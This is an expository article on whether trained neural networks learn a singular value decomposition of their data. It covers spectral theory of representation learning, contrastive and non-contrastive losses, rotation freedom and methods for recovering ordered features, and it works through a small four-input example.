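# Do Trained Neural Networks Learn a Singular Value Decomposition of Their Data?

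## What would it mean for a network to learn an SVD of its data?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers, and its last layer computes a prediction from that list. Researchers call the list a representation, each number in it a feature, and the part of the network that produces the list an encoder. The network learns its features during training, which adjusts its weights by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each aim to lower a loss (a numerical measure of error). These features often help with tasks very different from the one the network was trained on. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a doctoral thesis on why this happens, gives the example of a language model trained to fill in masked words, whose features then help to judge the sentiment of film reviews.

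According to several lines of theory, the features a trained network learns approximate the leading terms of a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra. In principle, one could compute these terms from the data without a network. This description doesn't specify which matrix, or more general object, is being decomposed. The word "learn" is also ambiguous, since it covers at least four different claims, some much easier to establish than others.

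### The decomposition and the best approximation

The SVD writes a matrix $M$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$M = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column $u_i$ and a row $v_i^\top$. The $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $s_i$ are never negative and run from largest to smallest. The $u_i$ are eigenvectors of $MM^\top$, which means that $MM^\top$ stretches them without turning them, and the squares of the singular values are the corresponding eigenvalues.

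The decomposition is useful because one can cut it short. Keeping the first $d$ pieces and dropping the rest gives the matrix of rank $d$ or less that is closest to $M$, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. This result is usually called the Eckart–Young theorem, after Eckart and Young (1936), *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*. They had in mind a table of test scores, with a row for each test and a column for each person, and psychologists of the time supposed that a few underlying abilities explained most of it. The credit is somewhat misplaced, since Stewart (1993), in *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition*, traces the approximation theorem to Erhard Schmidt in 1907, and the SVD itself to Eugenio Beltrami in 1873 and Camille Jordan in 1874.

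Eckart and Young described the best approximation as "usually unique". It is not unique when the last singular value kept equals the first one dropped, because several different approximations are then equally good. Some kinds of symmetry in the data force these two values to be equal, as in the four-input example below.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the SVD of a table of data, with one row per example, after subtracting the average of each column. The $v_i$ are then the directions in which the data vary most, and the squared singular values are proportional to the variance along each direction. The online tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* shows the leading directions for photographs of faces, drawn as images called eigenfaces. The first few show broad patterns of shading, and later ones show lips, eyes and shadows in more detail.

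### From matrices to functions

PCA gives only linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values or other raw measurements. A neural network can compute far more complicated functions of its input, so a theory of its features needs an SVD for functions. A vector with four entries is already a function that assigns a number to each of four items. With infinitely many possible inputs, the vector becomes a function $f(x)$, and the inner product of two vectors becomes the average of $f(x)g(x)$ over the data distribution. The matrix becomes an operator, a linear rule that turns one function into another.

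Schmidt's 1907 paper already worked in this setting. Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) state the modern form in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*. Every compact operator (roughly, one that finitely many terms can approximate as closely as one likes) has an SVD with singular functions in place of singular vectors, and keeping the first $d$ terms again gives the best approximation of rank $d$. When the operator is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the left and right singular functions coincide and are its eigenfunctions.

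Such operators often come from a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the similarity of two inputs. The kernel's operator replaces the value of $f$ at $x$ with a similarity-weighted average of $f$ over the data distribution. Its eigenfunctions therefore depend on both the kernel and the data, so changing how often each kind of input occurs generally changes them even if the kernel stays fixed.

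The other source is a pairing. In most kinds of training, each input $x$ comes with something else, which Zhai calls its context $a$. For an image classifier the context is the label. For a model trained on captioned photographs it is the caption, and for the masked-word model it is the text with words blanked out. The natural measure of association is the density ratio

$$\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)\,P(a)},$$

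the probability of seeing $x$ and $a$ together, divided by what it would be if they were independent. A value of 2 means that the pair turns up twice as often as chance would produce. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), a quantity that linguists have long used to score how strongly two words go together.

The density ratio has an operator attached to it, the expectation operator $T$. Given a function $g$ of the context, $T$ returns its average for each input: $(Tg)(x) = \mathbb{E}[g(a)\mid x]$. Zhai's gloss is practical. Suppose you have a predictor that works on captions, and someone hands you a photograph without one. The sensible thing is to average the predictor over the captions that the photograph might have had. The SVD of $T$ and an expansion of the density ratio are the same thing:

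$$\frac{P(x,a)}{P(x)P(a)} = \sum_i s_i\,\mu_i(x)\,\nu_i(a).$$

The first term is always trivial, so the terms of interest start with the second. Averaging a constant returns the same constant, so the constant function has singular value 1. No singular value can be larger, because averaging never increases the mean square of a function. *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* (2026) derives both facts and shows that every later singular function therefore has mean zero.

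These properties depend on weighting functions by the actual frequencies of inputs and contexts. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference* (2019) shows that weighting functions of the input by any other frequencies raises the largest singular value above 1.

### Why "the SVD of the data manifold" is ambiguous

People sometimes say that networks learn an SVD "of the data manifold". This refers to the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic data lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates it with faces. Most random grids of pixels are noise, and the grids that look like faces form a much smaller set, within which one can move gradually from one expression or pose to another. It also notes that machine-learning writers often misuse the term "manifold",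 since the low-dimensional set may not have the properties mathematicians require.

There is some evidence that it can lack them. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the vectors that four open language models assign to tokens, the word fragments they read. Near any point of a gently curved sheet, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ should grow like $r$ to the power of the sheet's dimension. In all four models, Robinson and colleagues found tokens where that power changed significantly with the radius. The test covers only those models' input vectors, and a token could fail it because the manifold is sharply curved or because there is no manifold.

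Any such test needs the bound on curvature. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved that for any finite table of distances, there is a smooth two-dimensional surface containing points with those distances to within any chosen tolerance. The surface is a thin tube around a graph whose edges have the required lengths. So without further assumptions about curvature, volume or the number of holes, the claim that the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold rules out essentially no finite set of distances.

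For the SVD question there is a more basic difficulty. A manifold is a set of points, and a set of points has no singular values. Only a linear map has them, so somebody has to choose one. Lakshmanan (2026), in *Learning in Function Spaces*, sets several of the options side by side as operators that a data distribution induces. The theories of neural networks draw mainly on five objects:

| Object | What its entries are | What its leading terms describe |
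|---|---|---|
| Input covariance | How two raw coordinates of the input vary together | Directions of greatest variance in the raw input, whatever the task |
| Graph Laplacian | Which inputs are neighbours, and how strongly | Functions that change least between neighbours, so clusters come first (here the leading terms have the smallest eigenvalues) |
| Input–output correlation | The average product of an input coordinate and a target coordinate | Linear directions in the input that go with the most variation in the target |
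| Density ratio of input and context | How much more often the two occur together than by chance | Functions of the input, linear or not, that are most predictable from the context |
| Kernel of the network | How similar two inputs are from the network's side | Functions that this architecture fits most quickly on this data |

The third and fifth come from the study of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that networks without nonlinearities learn the singular vectors of the input–output correlation one after another. It also describes the neural tangent kernel, under which two inputs are similar when the same small change in weights changes the network's output on both.

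Some of these objects are related. Zhai shows that if we link two inputs whenever they can lead to the same context, with a weight equal to the probability of that happening, the bottom eigenvectors of the resulting graph Laplacian (scaled by how often each input occurs) are exactly the top singular functions of the expectation operator. The others can differ widely. Two photographs may have similar pixel values but captions with nothing in common, so the covariance puts them close together while the density ratio puts them far apart.

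### Four inputs and four contexts

A case small enough to do by hand makes the differences concrete. Take four equally likely inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and four contexts. Each input has a matching context, and the inputs come in two pairs of partners. The conditional probabilities $P(a\mid x)$ are:

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
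| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $x_4$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be "cat" and "dog", $x_3$ and $x_4$ "car" and "van", and the contexts typical neighbouring words. Every column sums to 1, so the contexts are equally likely too. The density ratio is therefore four times each table entry, which gives 2 for a match, 1.2 for a partner and 0.4 for the rest.

Applying the expectation operator to a function of the context means multiplying this table by a list of four numbers. The constant list $(1,1,1,1)$ is unchanged, so its singular value is 1. For $(1,1,-1,-1)$, the first row gives $0.5+0.3-0.1-0.1=0.6$, the second row also gives 0.6, and the last two give $-0.6$. The result is 0.6 times the original list, so this is a singular function with singular value 0.6, and it only separates one pair from the other. For $(1,-1,0,0)$, the rows give $0.2, -0.2, 0,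 0$, so the singular value is 0.2, and the same is true of $(0,0,1,-1)$. The four singular values are therefore 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The usual way to compare terms is by their squares, leaving out the constant. These are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so the function that separates the pairs accounts for $0.36/0.44$ of the total, or about 82%. An encoder limited to one feature should learn this function. Together with the constant, it gives a density ratio of $1+0.6=1.6$ within a pair and $1-0.6=0.4$ across pairs. The cross-pair values are exact, while the true within-pair values, 2 and 1.2, are both replaced by their average. The mean squared error is 0.08, the sum of the two dropped squares, and by the approximation theorem no other single feature gives a smaller error.

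The theory does not uniquely determine the second feature. Distinguishing $x_1$ from $x_2$ reduces the error by 0.04, and so does distinguishing $x_3$ from $x_4$. The feature $(1,-1,1,-1)$ achieves half of each reduction, for the same total, and every other normalised mixture of the two also reduces the error by 0.04. Two training runs could therefore both reach the optimum but learn different second features. Ordinary class labels are an extreme case of this ambiguity. Zhai shows that when each input has exactly one label, there is one singular value of 1 for each class, and the rest are 0. The leading functions are then all the functions that are constant on each class, and they have no order among themselves.

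Even when there are no ties, the loss can leave the features ambiguous. Many losses depend on the features only through inner products, such as the product of an input's feature vector with a context's feature vector. Applying the same rotation to both sets of vectors preserves every inner product, so the loss doesn't change. Because of this rotation freedom, training can fix the leading subspace (all linear combinations of the top $d$ singular functions) and leave the individual features as arbitrary mixtures. This is harmless for some purposes, such as fitting a linear probe, which is a linear predictor trained on the frozen features and can undo the mixing. It matters more to someone who wants to interpret single features or discard the least important ones. Varıcı and colleagues add a statistical drawback. A penalty on large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, should fall more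 heavily on the features with small singular values, but those features can't be identified after mixing.

The same four inputs also show that the result depends on which object is decomposed. Suppose the network receives each input as a one-hot code, a list with a single 1 in the position of that input and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of these codes has the same variance, 0.25, in all three non-constant directions, so PCA on the inputs does not reveal the pairs. Neither does the kernel of a single linear layer on these codes, because every two distinct inputs are equally dissimilar under it. PMI does reveal the pairs, but it moves the constant function from first place to second. Its singular values, with contexts weighted by their frequency as before, are about 0.68 for the function that separates the pairs, 0.24 for the constant and 0.13 for each of the other two. In a less symmetric example,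 the functions themselves would also differ.

### Older methods that compute the decomposition directly

People were computing such functions deliberately long before anyone asked whether networks learn them. Latent semantic analysis, from around 1990, applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document and uses the leading vectors as coordinates for words and documents. Belkin and Niyogi (2003), in *Laplacian Eigenmaps for Dimensionality Reduction and Data Representation*, link nearby data points into a graph and use the bottom eigenvectors of its Laplacian as coordinates. They justify this by showing that the graph Laplacian corresponds to the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which governs how heat spreads over a curved surface. This is probably the closest thing to a literal SVD "of the manifold". Diffusion maps, from 2006, start from a random walk on a similar graph and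 multiply each coordinate by its eigenvalue once per step, so fine distinctions fade first. (If the walk used the four-input table, two steps would scale the separation between pairs by 0.36 and the finer distinctions by 0.04.) Bengio, Delalleau and colleagues, in *Learning eigenfunctions links spectral embedding and kernel PCA* (2004), showed that Laplacian eigenmaps, several related methods and kernel PCA are all special cases of learning the principal eigenfunctions of an operator defined by a kernel and the data density. Unlike these methods, a network is usually trained with a loss that involves only predictions or similarities, so any decomposition has to arise as a side effect.

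### Four claims

"Networks learn an SVD of their data" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

1. *The optimum spans the leading subspace.* Among all possible encoders with $d$ features, the ones that minimise the loss have features whose linear combinations are those of the top $d$ singular functions. This is pure mathematics about a loss. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, a paper that shares the thesis's title and theory, prove versions of it for a large class of training methods. In the four-input case it means that a single feature must take one value on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and another on $x_3$ and $x_4$.

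2. *Training recovers the separate functions, in order.* Feature one is then the top singular function, feature two the next, and so on. Rotation freedom stands in the way, and Varıcı and colleagues argue that widely used objectives recover only the subspace. They describe modified objectives that do pin the functions down, on the assumption that all singular values are distinct, which the four-input example violates.

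3. *Gradient descent reaches the optimum.* A theorem about the best possible encoder does not show that a particular network, with its own architecture and a finite training run, gets there. Zhai and colleagues say openly that they leave this to future work, since it requires "an expressive model architecture and a good optimizer". A run that stops early might hold only the first few functions, or something else entirely.

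4. *Large trained models show the result.* This is a matter of measurement, and a hard one. Zhai observes that the texts of up to 512 tokens over a vocabulary of 30,000 form a finite set, so in principle the operator is just a big matrix. The number of rows, however, has about 2,300 digits. Nobody can compute the predicted functions for a full language model and compare, so tests have to use small or artificial data, or else look for indirect signs.

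Indirect signs, such as a main feature that separates animals from vehicles, are weak evidence that a model follows the density ratio in particular. Such a feature fits PMI and the graph Laplacian equally well, because in data with clear clusters, the leading components of all three separate those clusters. To show which one a model follows, an experiment needs data on which those components differ.

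## Which training losses have an SVD as their optimum?

Several common losses, most of them built from squared errors, reach their minimum exactly when the encoder's features span a leading subspace. The proofs all use the fact that the squared error of approximating the density ratio with a set of features equals a constant plus two averages, both of which can be estimated from a sample of training pairs. *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* shows this for general pairs. The error can therefore be estimated, up to the constant, without knowing the density ratio, which is unknown for real data.

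The object being decomposed is the expectation operator $T$, which averages a function of the context for each input. Its counterpart $T^*$ works in the other direction and averages a function of the input for each context. The singular functions come in pairs, which the two operators turn into each other up to a factor:

$$T\nu_i = s_i\,\mu_i, \qquad T^*\mu_i = s_i\,\nu_i.$$

Applying $T^*$ and then $T$ multiplies $\mu_i$ by $s_i^2$, so the $\mu_i$ are the eigenfunctions of $TT^*$. We can picture $TT^*$ as going from an input to one of its possible contexts, and then to an input that could have produced that context.

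### A contrastive loss that is a factorisation error

Contrastive learning uses altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped, blurred or recoloured photographs. Two copies of the same photograph form a positive pair. Minimising the loss pulls the representation vectors of a positive pair together and pushes those of unrelated copies apart. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) designed a version of this loss whose optimum has an explicit formula.

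They begin with a graph that has a node for every possible altered copy. The weight $w_{xx'}$ of an edge is the probability that a random photograph yields the copies $x$ and $x'$, and $w_x$ is the total weight at $x$. Dividing each weight by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$ gives a matrix $M$, which is far too large to store. Suppose we want to approximate it with $k$ numbers $u_x$ for each copy. The squared error is

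$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(M_{xx'}-u_x^\top u_{x'}\right)^2,$$

and the Eckart–Young theorem says that the best $u_x$ come from the top $k$ eigenvectors.

The next step replaces the list of vectors with a network $f$, by setting $u_x=\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\sum_{x,x'}M_{xx'}^2\;-\;2\sum_{x,x'}w_{xx'}\,f(x)^\top f(x')\;+\;\sum_{x,x'}w_xw_{x'}\left(f(x)^\top f(x')\right)^2.$$

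The first sum doesn't involve $f$, so training can ignore it. In the second, the square roots have cancelled, and the remaining weight $w_{xx'}$ is just the probability of drawing that positive pair. In the third, $w_xw_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing the two copies independently. Both sums are therefore averages over things one can sample, and what remains is the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

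Here $x^+$ is another copy of the same photograph and $x^-$ is an independent copy. The minimum loss is minus the sum of the top $k$ squared eigenvalues.

The four-input example confirms this. Treat each context as a copy of the matching input, so that the table gives the probability of the second copy given the first. All four inputs are equally likely, so the scaled matrix is the table itself, with eigenvalues 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With two features, the best encoder gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ (cat and dog) the vector $(1, 0.775)$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ (car and van) the vector $(1,-0.775)$, where 0.775 is the square root of 0.6. The inner product is 1.6 between two animals or two vehicles and 0.4 between an animal and a vehicle. A positive pair stays within its category 80% of the time, so its average inner product is $0.8\times1.6+0.2\times0.4=1.36$. Independent copies share a category half the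 time, so their average squared inner product is $0.5\times2.56+0.5\times0.16=1.36$. The loss is therefore $-2\times1.36+1.36=-1.36$, which matches the formula $-(1^2+0.6^2)$. An encoder that gives every input the same vector can't get below $-1$, and one that separates cat from dog but not animals from vehicles can't get below $-1.04$.

Rotating the features by 45 degrees changes the two vectors to roughly $(0.16, 1.25)$ for the animals and $(1.25, 0.16)$ for the vehicles. Rotation by any angle preserves all inner products, so the loss is still $-1.36$. But someone inspecting the features would describe the two encoders differently. The original encoder has a constant feature and one that contrasts the categories, while the rotated one seems to have a vehicle detector and an animal detector.

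Varıcı and colleagues extend the derivation to separate encoders for inputs and contexts, such as photographs and captions. At the optimum, each encoder recovers the leading subspace of its side of the data.

### Squared-error prediction and the loss kernel

Supervised learning with a squared error also leads to a decomposition when a linear layer predicts the target $a$ from the $d$ features of an encoder $\Phi$. The best possible prediction for an input $x$ is the average target $\mathbb{E}[a\mid x]$. The loss is the scatter of the targets around this average, which no encoder can reduce, plus the squared distance between the prediction and the average. Minimising this distance with $d$ features is a low-rank approximation problem whose solution is a PCA of the conditional averages.

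Zhai and colleagues prove that the optimal features span the top eigenfunctions of $T\Lambda T^*$. This is not quite the SVD of $T$, because the numerical values of the targets also matter. The operator $\Lambda$ comes from a "loss kernel", a similarity between contexts determined by the choice of loss. For squared error, the loss kernel is the inner product of the two targets, after subtracting their mean if the linear layer has a bias term.

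The loss kernel can change which function comes first. Suppose each context in the four-input example specifies two target numbers. The first is $+1$ for the animal contexts and $-1$ for the vehicle contexts. The second is 10 for $a_1$, $-10$ for $a_2$, and 0 for the rest. Averaged over the table, the first target is $0.6$ for the animals and $-0.6$ for the vehicles, with a mean square of 0.36. The second is 2 for cat, $-2$ for dog and 0 for the vehicles, with a mean square of 2. An encoder with a single feature should therefore separate cat from dog but not animals from vehicles, even though $T$ has not changed. If we record the second target in units ten times larger, its mean square falls to 0.02 and the order reverses.

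For classification with one-hot labels, the loss kernel weights each class by its frequency. For example, if three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data and there is no label noise, all three are tied under $T$ alone. But with squared error, no bias term and two features, the optimal encoder represents the two more common classes and drops the rarest. Zhai and colleagues connect this to the known difficulty of learning small classes. They show that dividing each example's loss by the square root of its class's frequency, and allowing a bias, restores the plain decomposition of $T$. These results determine the span of the features but not the exact arrangement known as neural collapse, which involves training dynamics.

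A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and reconstructs the original. In Zhai and colleagues' theorem for squared reconstruction error, the loss kernel is the inner product of two originals. For images, this ranks features partly by how much pixel variation they explain, so a detail that covers only a few pixels counts for little, even if it can be inferred reliably from the corrupted copy. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) obtains a result of the same form when the target is a vector of other features. The best $d$-dimensional summary again spans a top singular subspace, with an arbitrary rotation.

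Two further types of loss in Zhai and colleagues' list need no loss kernel. Non-contrastive learning trains the network only to give two copies of an input similar vectors, and it prevents the trivial solution of a constant vector by requiring the features to be uncorrelated and to have variance 1. The mean squared difference between two copies is then $2-2r$ for each feature, where $r$ is the feature's correlation across copies, so minimising the loss selects the features that are most stable across copies. If we again treat the table as giving pairs of copies, the animal–vehicle feature has a loss of $2-1.2=0.8$ and the cat–dog feature has a loss of $2-0.4=1.6$.

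*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves the corresponding statement for two views of the same instance. The proof explicitly requires the usual gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. It also requires the two views to be independent draws given the original, which ensures that no eigenvalue is negative.

Negative eigenvalues matter in the other case, graph embedding. The loss there is the squared difference between the vectors at the two ends of an edge, with the same constraint on the features. Zhai and colleagues show that its minimiser spans the top singular functions, but this holds only if the graph has no large negative eigenvalues. Consider a ring of four nodes and the function that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from node to node. Averaging over a node's neighbours flips the function's sign and leaves its size unchanged, so its eigenvalue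 is $-1$ and its singular value is 1, the highest possible. But the function differs across every edge, so it has the highest loss among functions of the same size.

### Self-supervised methods and their classical counterparts

*Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) matches three popular methods with older ones. It represents the training data with a relation matrix, which has a 1 wherever two samples are related, such as two copies of the same photograph.

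| Method | How it avoids a constant output | Classical counterpart | What the exact match requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Penalises features with low variance and features that correlate with each other | Laplacian eigenmaps | Both penalties must be exactly zero |
| SimCLR | Pushes unrelated samples apart | Multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their inner products fit a given table (as in the method ISOMAP) | Squared error in place of cross-entropy, and plain distances in place of exponentials |
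| Barlow Twins | Makes each feature agree across two copies and the different features uncorrelated | Kernel canonical correlation analysis, which finds the features of two views that correlate most | A rescaling of the weights |

The matches are therefore with idealised versions of the methods, and SimCLR needs a different loss from the one people use. In all three cases, the relation matrix determines the left singular vectors of the table of representations but leaves the right ones free, which is rotation freedom again. The methods differ in how many independent directions they keep. According to Balestriero and LeCun, SimCLR and Barlow Twins reduce the representation to the rank of the relation matrix. VICReg can keep all its dimensions in use with the right settings, which may help when the chosen relations don't suit the later task.

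These results are weaker when the relation matrix comes from a finite training set. Ordinary training links each photograph only to its own copies, so the matrix splits into small separate blocks with identical eigenvalues. At the optimum, copies of one photograph share a vector, but two photographs of cats need not be any closer together than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. HaoChen and colleagues avoid this by using the graph of all possible images, where a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can connect two bulldogs that look very different. They note that a graph of the training images alone would have almost no edges. A network trained on a finite set therefore has to make up for the missing links by giving similar images similar vectors, and how it does so depends on its architecture.

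### When the leading subspace is the best choice

None of this yet explains why the leading functions should be useful for other tasks. Zhai and colleagues address the question by defining which tasks suit a context. Take a target function $f$ with mean zero and write it as a mixture of the singular functions, $f=\sum_i u_i\mu_i$. Its compatibility with the context is

$$c(f)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i s_i^2u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}},$$

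a number between 0 and 1. It is high if the target consists mostly of functions that the context predicts well. In practical terms, someone who only ever saw the contexts could still learn to predict a highly compatible target. Distinguishing animals from vehicles has compatibility 0.6 in the four-input example, and distinguishing cat from dog has 0.2.

The theorem then considers every target with variance 1 and compatibility at least $1-\epsilon$. It scores an encoder by the worst squared error that the best linear probe makes on any of these targets. Among all encoders with $d$ features, the ones with the lowest score are exactly those that span the top $d$ singular functions, and their score is

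$$\frac{s_1^2-(1-\epsilon)^2}{s_1^2-s_{d+1}^2}.$$

In the four-input example, for compatibility of at least 0.5, a probe on a single feature may miss up to $(0.36-0.25)/(0.36-0.04)$, or about 0.34, of the target's variance. A second feature doesn't lower this figure, because if it separates cat from dog, the worst target depends on the difference between car and van, and vice versa.

The theorem covers fewer targets than the word "compatible" suggests. It requires $(1-\epsilon)^2$ to be at least the average of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, which implies that, when $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$, every target in the class has at least half of its variance along the first singular function. Many tasks of practical interest presumably don't meet this condition. The definition of compatibility also uses the same singular functions that the encoder is supposed to learn, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether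 judging the sentiment of a film review is compatible with filling in masked words. For less compatible targets, the only result is negative: for any encoder, some target at that level of compatibility has an error at least as large as the formula's value.

HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee is about class labels and doesn't depend on a single dominant function. It uses two properties of the graph of altered copies: the error rate $\alpha$ of a classifier that predicts the class from an altered copy, and a measure of how many connections one has to cut to split the graph into about $k/2$ parts, where $k$ is the number of features. If $k$ is at least twice the number of classes, a linear probe's error is at most about $\alpha$ divided by the square of the second quantity, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. HaoChen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ is tiny for photographs, because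 cropping or blurring a photo of a husky almost never produces the same picture as cropping or blurring one of a Birman cat. The guarantee is then strong as long as there are more than enough features to cover the graph's natural clusters.

### What the theorems leave out

All these results are about the best possible encoder, and because of rotation freedom they fix only the span of its features.

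A second gap is that Zhai and colleagues prove their theorems for an encoder that can be any function. HaoChen and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumption that the network can compute at least one minimiser of the loss. If it can't, the network's optimum may be a different set of functions.

The theorems also don't cover whether an optimizer reaches the optimum. The evidence is fairly encouraging for an optimizer that can adjust functions directly. *Learning Conditional Expectation Operators via Functional Newton Updates* proves that for the two-encoder squared-error loss, every local minimum without redundant features is a global one. Balestriero and LeCun, by contrast, describe other selections of eigenvectors as local minima of a VICReg-type loss with the same algebraic form. The four-input example supports the more optimistic view. Start from the encoder with a constant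 feature and a cat–dog feature, where the contrastive loss is $-1.04$. Turning the second feature slightly towards the animal–vehicle function lowers the loss immediately, and halfway there it is $-1.12$. The starting point is therefore a saddle, and a small push is enough to escape it. But a real optimizer changes weights, not functions, and this argument doesn't cover that case. In a small test with abalone data, Zhai and colleagues found close but imperfect agreement.

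People often train with losses that differ from the ones in the theorems. HaoChen and colleagues' own implementation rescales every representation vector to length 1 before computing the loss. According to Varıcı and colleagues, this makes training much more stable and improves performance by about 10% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. With this rescaling, the minimisers no longer correspond to the true leading subspace.

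### Recovering the functions in order

Varıcı and colleagues describe two practical ways to undo the rotation. The first, joint nesting, changes the training loss to the sum of the original loss on the first feature alone, on the first two features, and so on. In the four-input example, the rotated and unrotated encoders both reach a loss of $-1.36$ with two features. With only the first feature, however, the unrotated encoder reaches $-1$, the best possible, while the encoder rotated by 45 degrees reaches $-0.72$. The summed loss is therefore lower for the unrotated encoder, at $-2.36$ compared with $-2.08$. Matryoshka representation learning (2022) had already used the same idea to train embeddings that users can shorten as needed.

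The second method, Rayleigh–Ritz, works on a network after training. It first converts the features to an orthonormal set and then measures how strongly each feature correlates with each other feature across positive pairs. For the rotated encoder this gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0.6. Its eigenvectors give the mixtures that turn the "animal" and "vehicle" detectors back into a constant and a contrast. Since this needs only the network's outputs, one can apply it to a commercial embedding model without access to the weights.

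To test both methods, Varıcı and colleagues constructed kernels from known functions, such as Legendre polynomials, and trained networks to recover those functions. In one setting with four functions, the spectral contrastive loss with joint nesting had a mean squared error of 0.077, on a scale where two unrelated functions differ by 2. VICReg's error was 0.40 with Rayleigh–Ritz and 0.84 with joint nesting. They attribute VICReg's larger errors to the bias introduced by estimating covariances from small batches. Their own non-contrastive loss, which splits each batch in two to remove this bias, had errors of 0.12 and 0.14.

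They also trained image networks with 512 features and kept only the first few. In three of four combinations of dataset and training loss, both methods did at least as well, for every number of features kept, as a separate network trained with that many features. The exception was the contrastive loss on ImageNette, where Rayleigh–Ritz did worse. They suspect the cause was the rescaling to length 1, which made the eigenvalues decay much more slowly, so cutting off the later features lost more information.

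Neither method can separate functions with equal singular values, such as the cat–dog and car–van features.

### When the leading subspace contains the causes of the data

Another line of work asks when the leading subspace has a meaning of its own. Suppose a few hidden variables, such as an object's position and the lighting, generate each image through an unknown and possibly very complicated process. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives conditions under which training recovers these variables. LeJEPA, introduced in 2025, trains an encoder to give related views similar vectors while keeping the overall distribution of the vectors close to a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

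In the case they analyse, the latents $z$ are themselves independent standard Gaussians. The second view comes from slightly changed latents,

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between views. The expectation operator for such pairs has known eigenfunctions, the Hermite polynomials, and a polynomial of degree $m$ has eigenvalue $\rho^m$. With $\rho=0.9$, linear functions of the latents have eigenvalue 0.9, quadratic ones 0.81 and cubic ones about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion makes a feature less stable between views. So if the encoder has as many features as there are latents, the leading subspace after the constant consists of exactly the linear functions of the latents. The optimal encoder recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection, however complicated the process that turned them into images.

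This proof requires only the covariance constraint of non-contrastive learning, not LeJEPA's full Gaussian constraint, but the latents must be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same between views, only those with Gaussian latents make every optimal encoder linear in the latents. They also bound the error when training stops short of the optimum.

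The experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. With simulated Gaussian latents, a linear readout between representation and latents explained over 99.9% of the variance in up to 2,048 dimensions, under both LeJEPA's constraint and VICReg's. At 4,096 dimensions, LeJEPA's figure fell to 66%, but a larger batch size restored it. For images of a two-joint robot arm, the readout explained up to 95% of the variance when the joint angles were Gaussian, but never more than 50% when a trained controller produced the movements. Those movements broke several assumptions at once, so the result doesn't show which one matters most.

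One of the broken assumptions was that all latents change at the same rate. Suppose a slow latent has a correlation of 0.95 between views and a fast one has 0.8. The square of the slow latent then has eigenvalue $0.95^2\approx0.90$ and ranks above the fast latent. Under the covariance constraint alone, an encoder with two features would represent the slow latent and its square, and omit the fast latent. LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint excludes that solution, because a variable and its square aren't jointly Gaussian, but it doesn't guarantee by itself that the encoder recovers the latents. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral distortion that scrambles two latents and leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026), which constructs counterexamples for methods of this kind, also notes that the positive results combine the Gaussian constraint with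 assumptions about how the latents change.

The remaining rotation is a limitation for anyone who wants position and lighting as separate features. *DSReg* (2026) starts from this limitation and aims to recover each latent individually, up to relabelling and sign. Ordered extraction can't help in the case that Klindt and colleagues analyse, because all the latents share the eigenvalue $\rho$. It could help if the latents changed at slightly different rates. For example, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.9, every linear function still ranks above every nonlinear one, whose eigenvalue is at most 0.81. If each latent also has a different eigenvalue, joint nesting with the covariance constraint would recover the latents one by one at the optimum.

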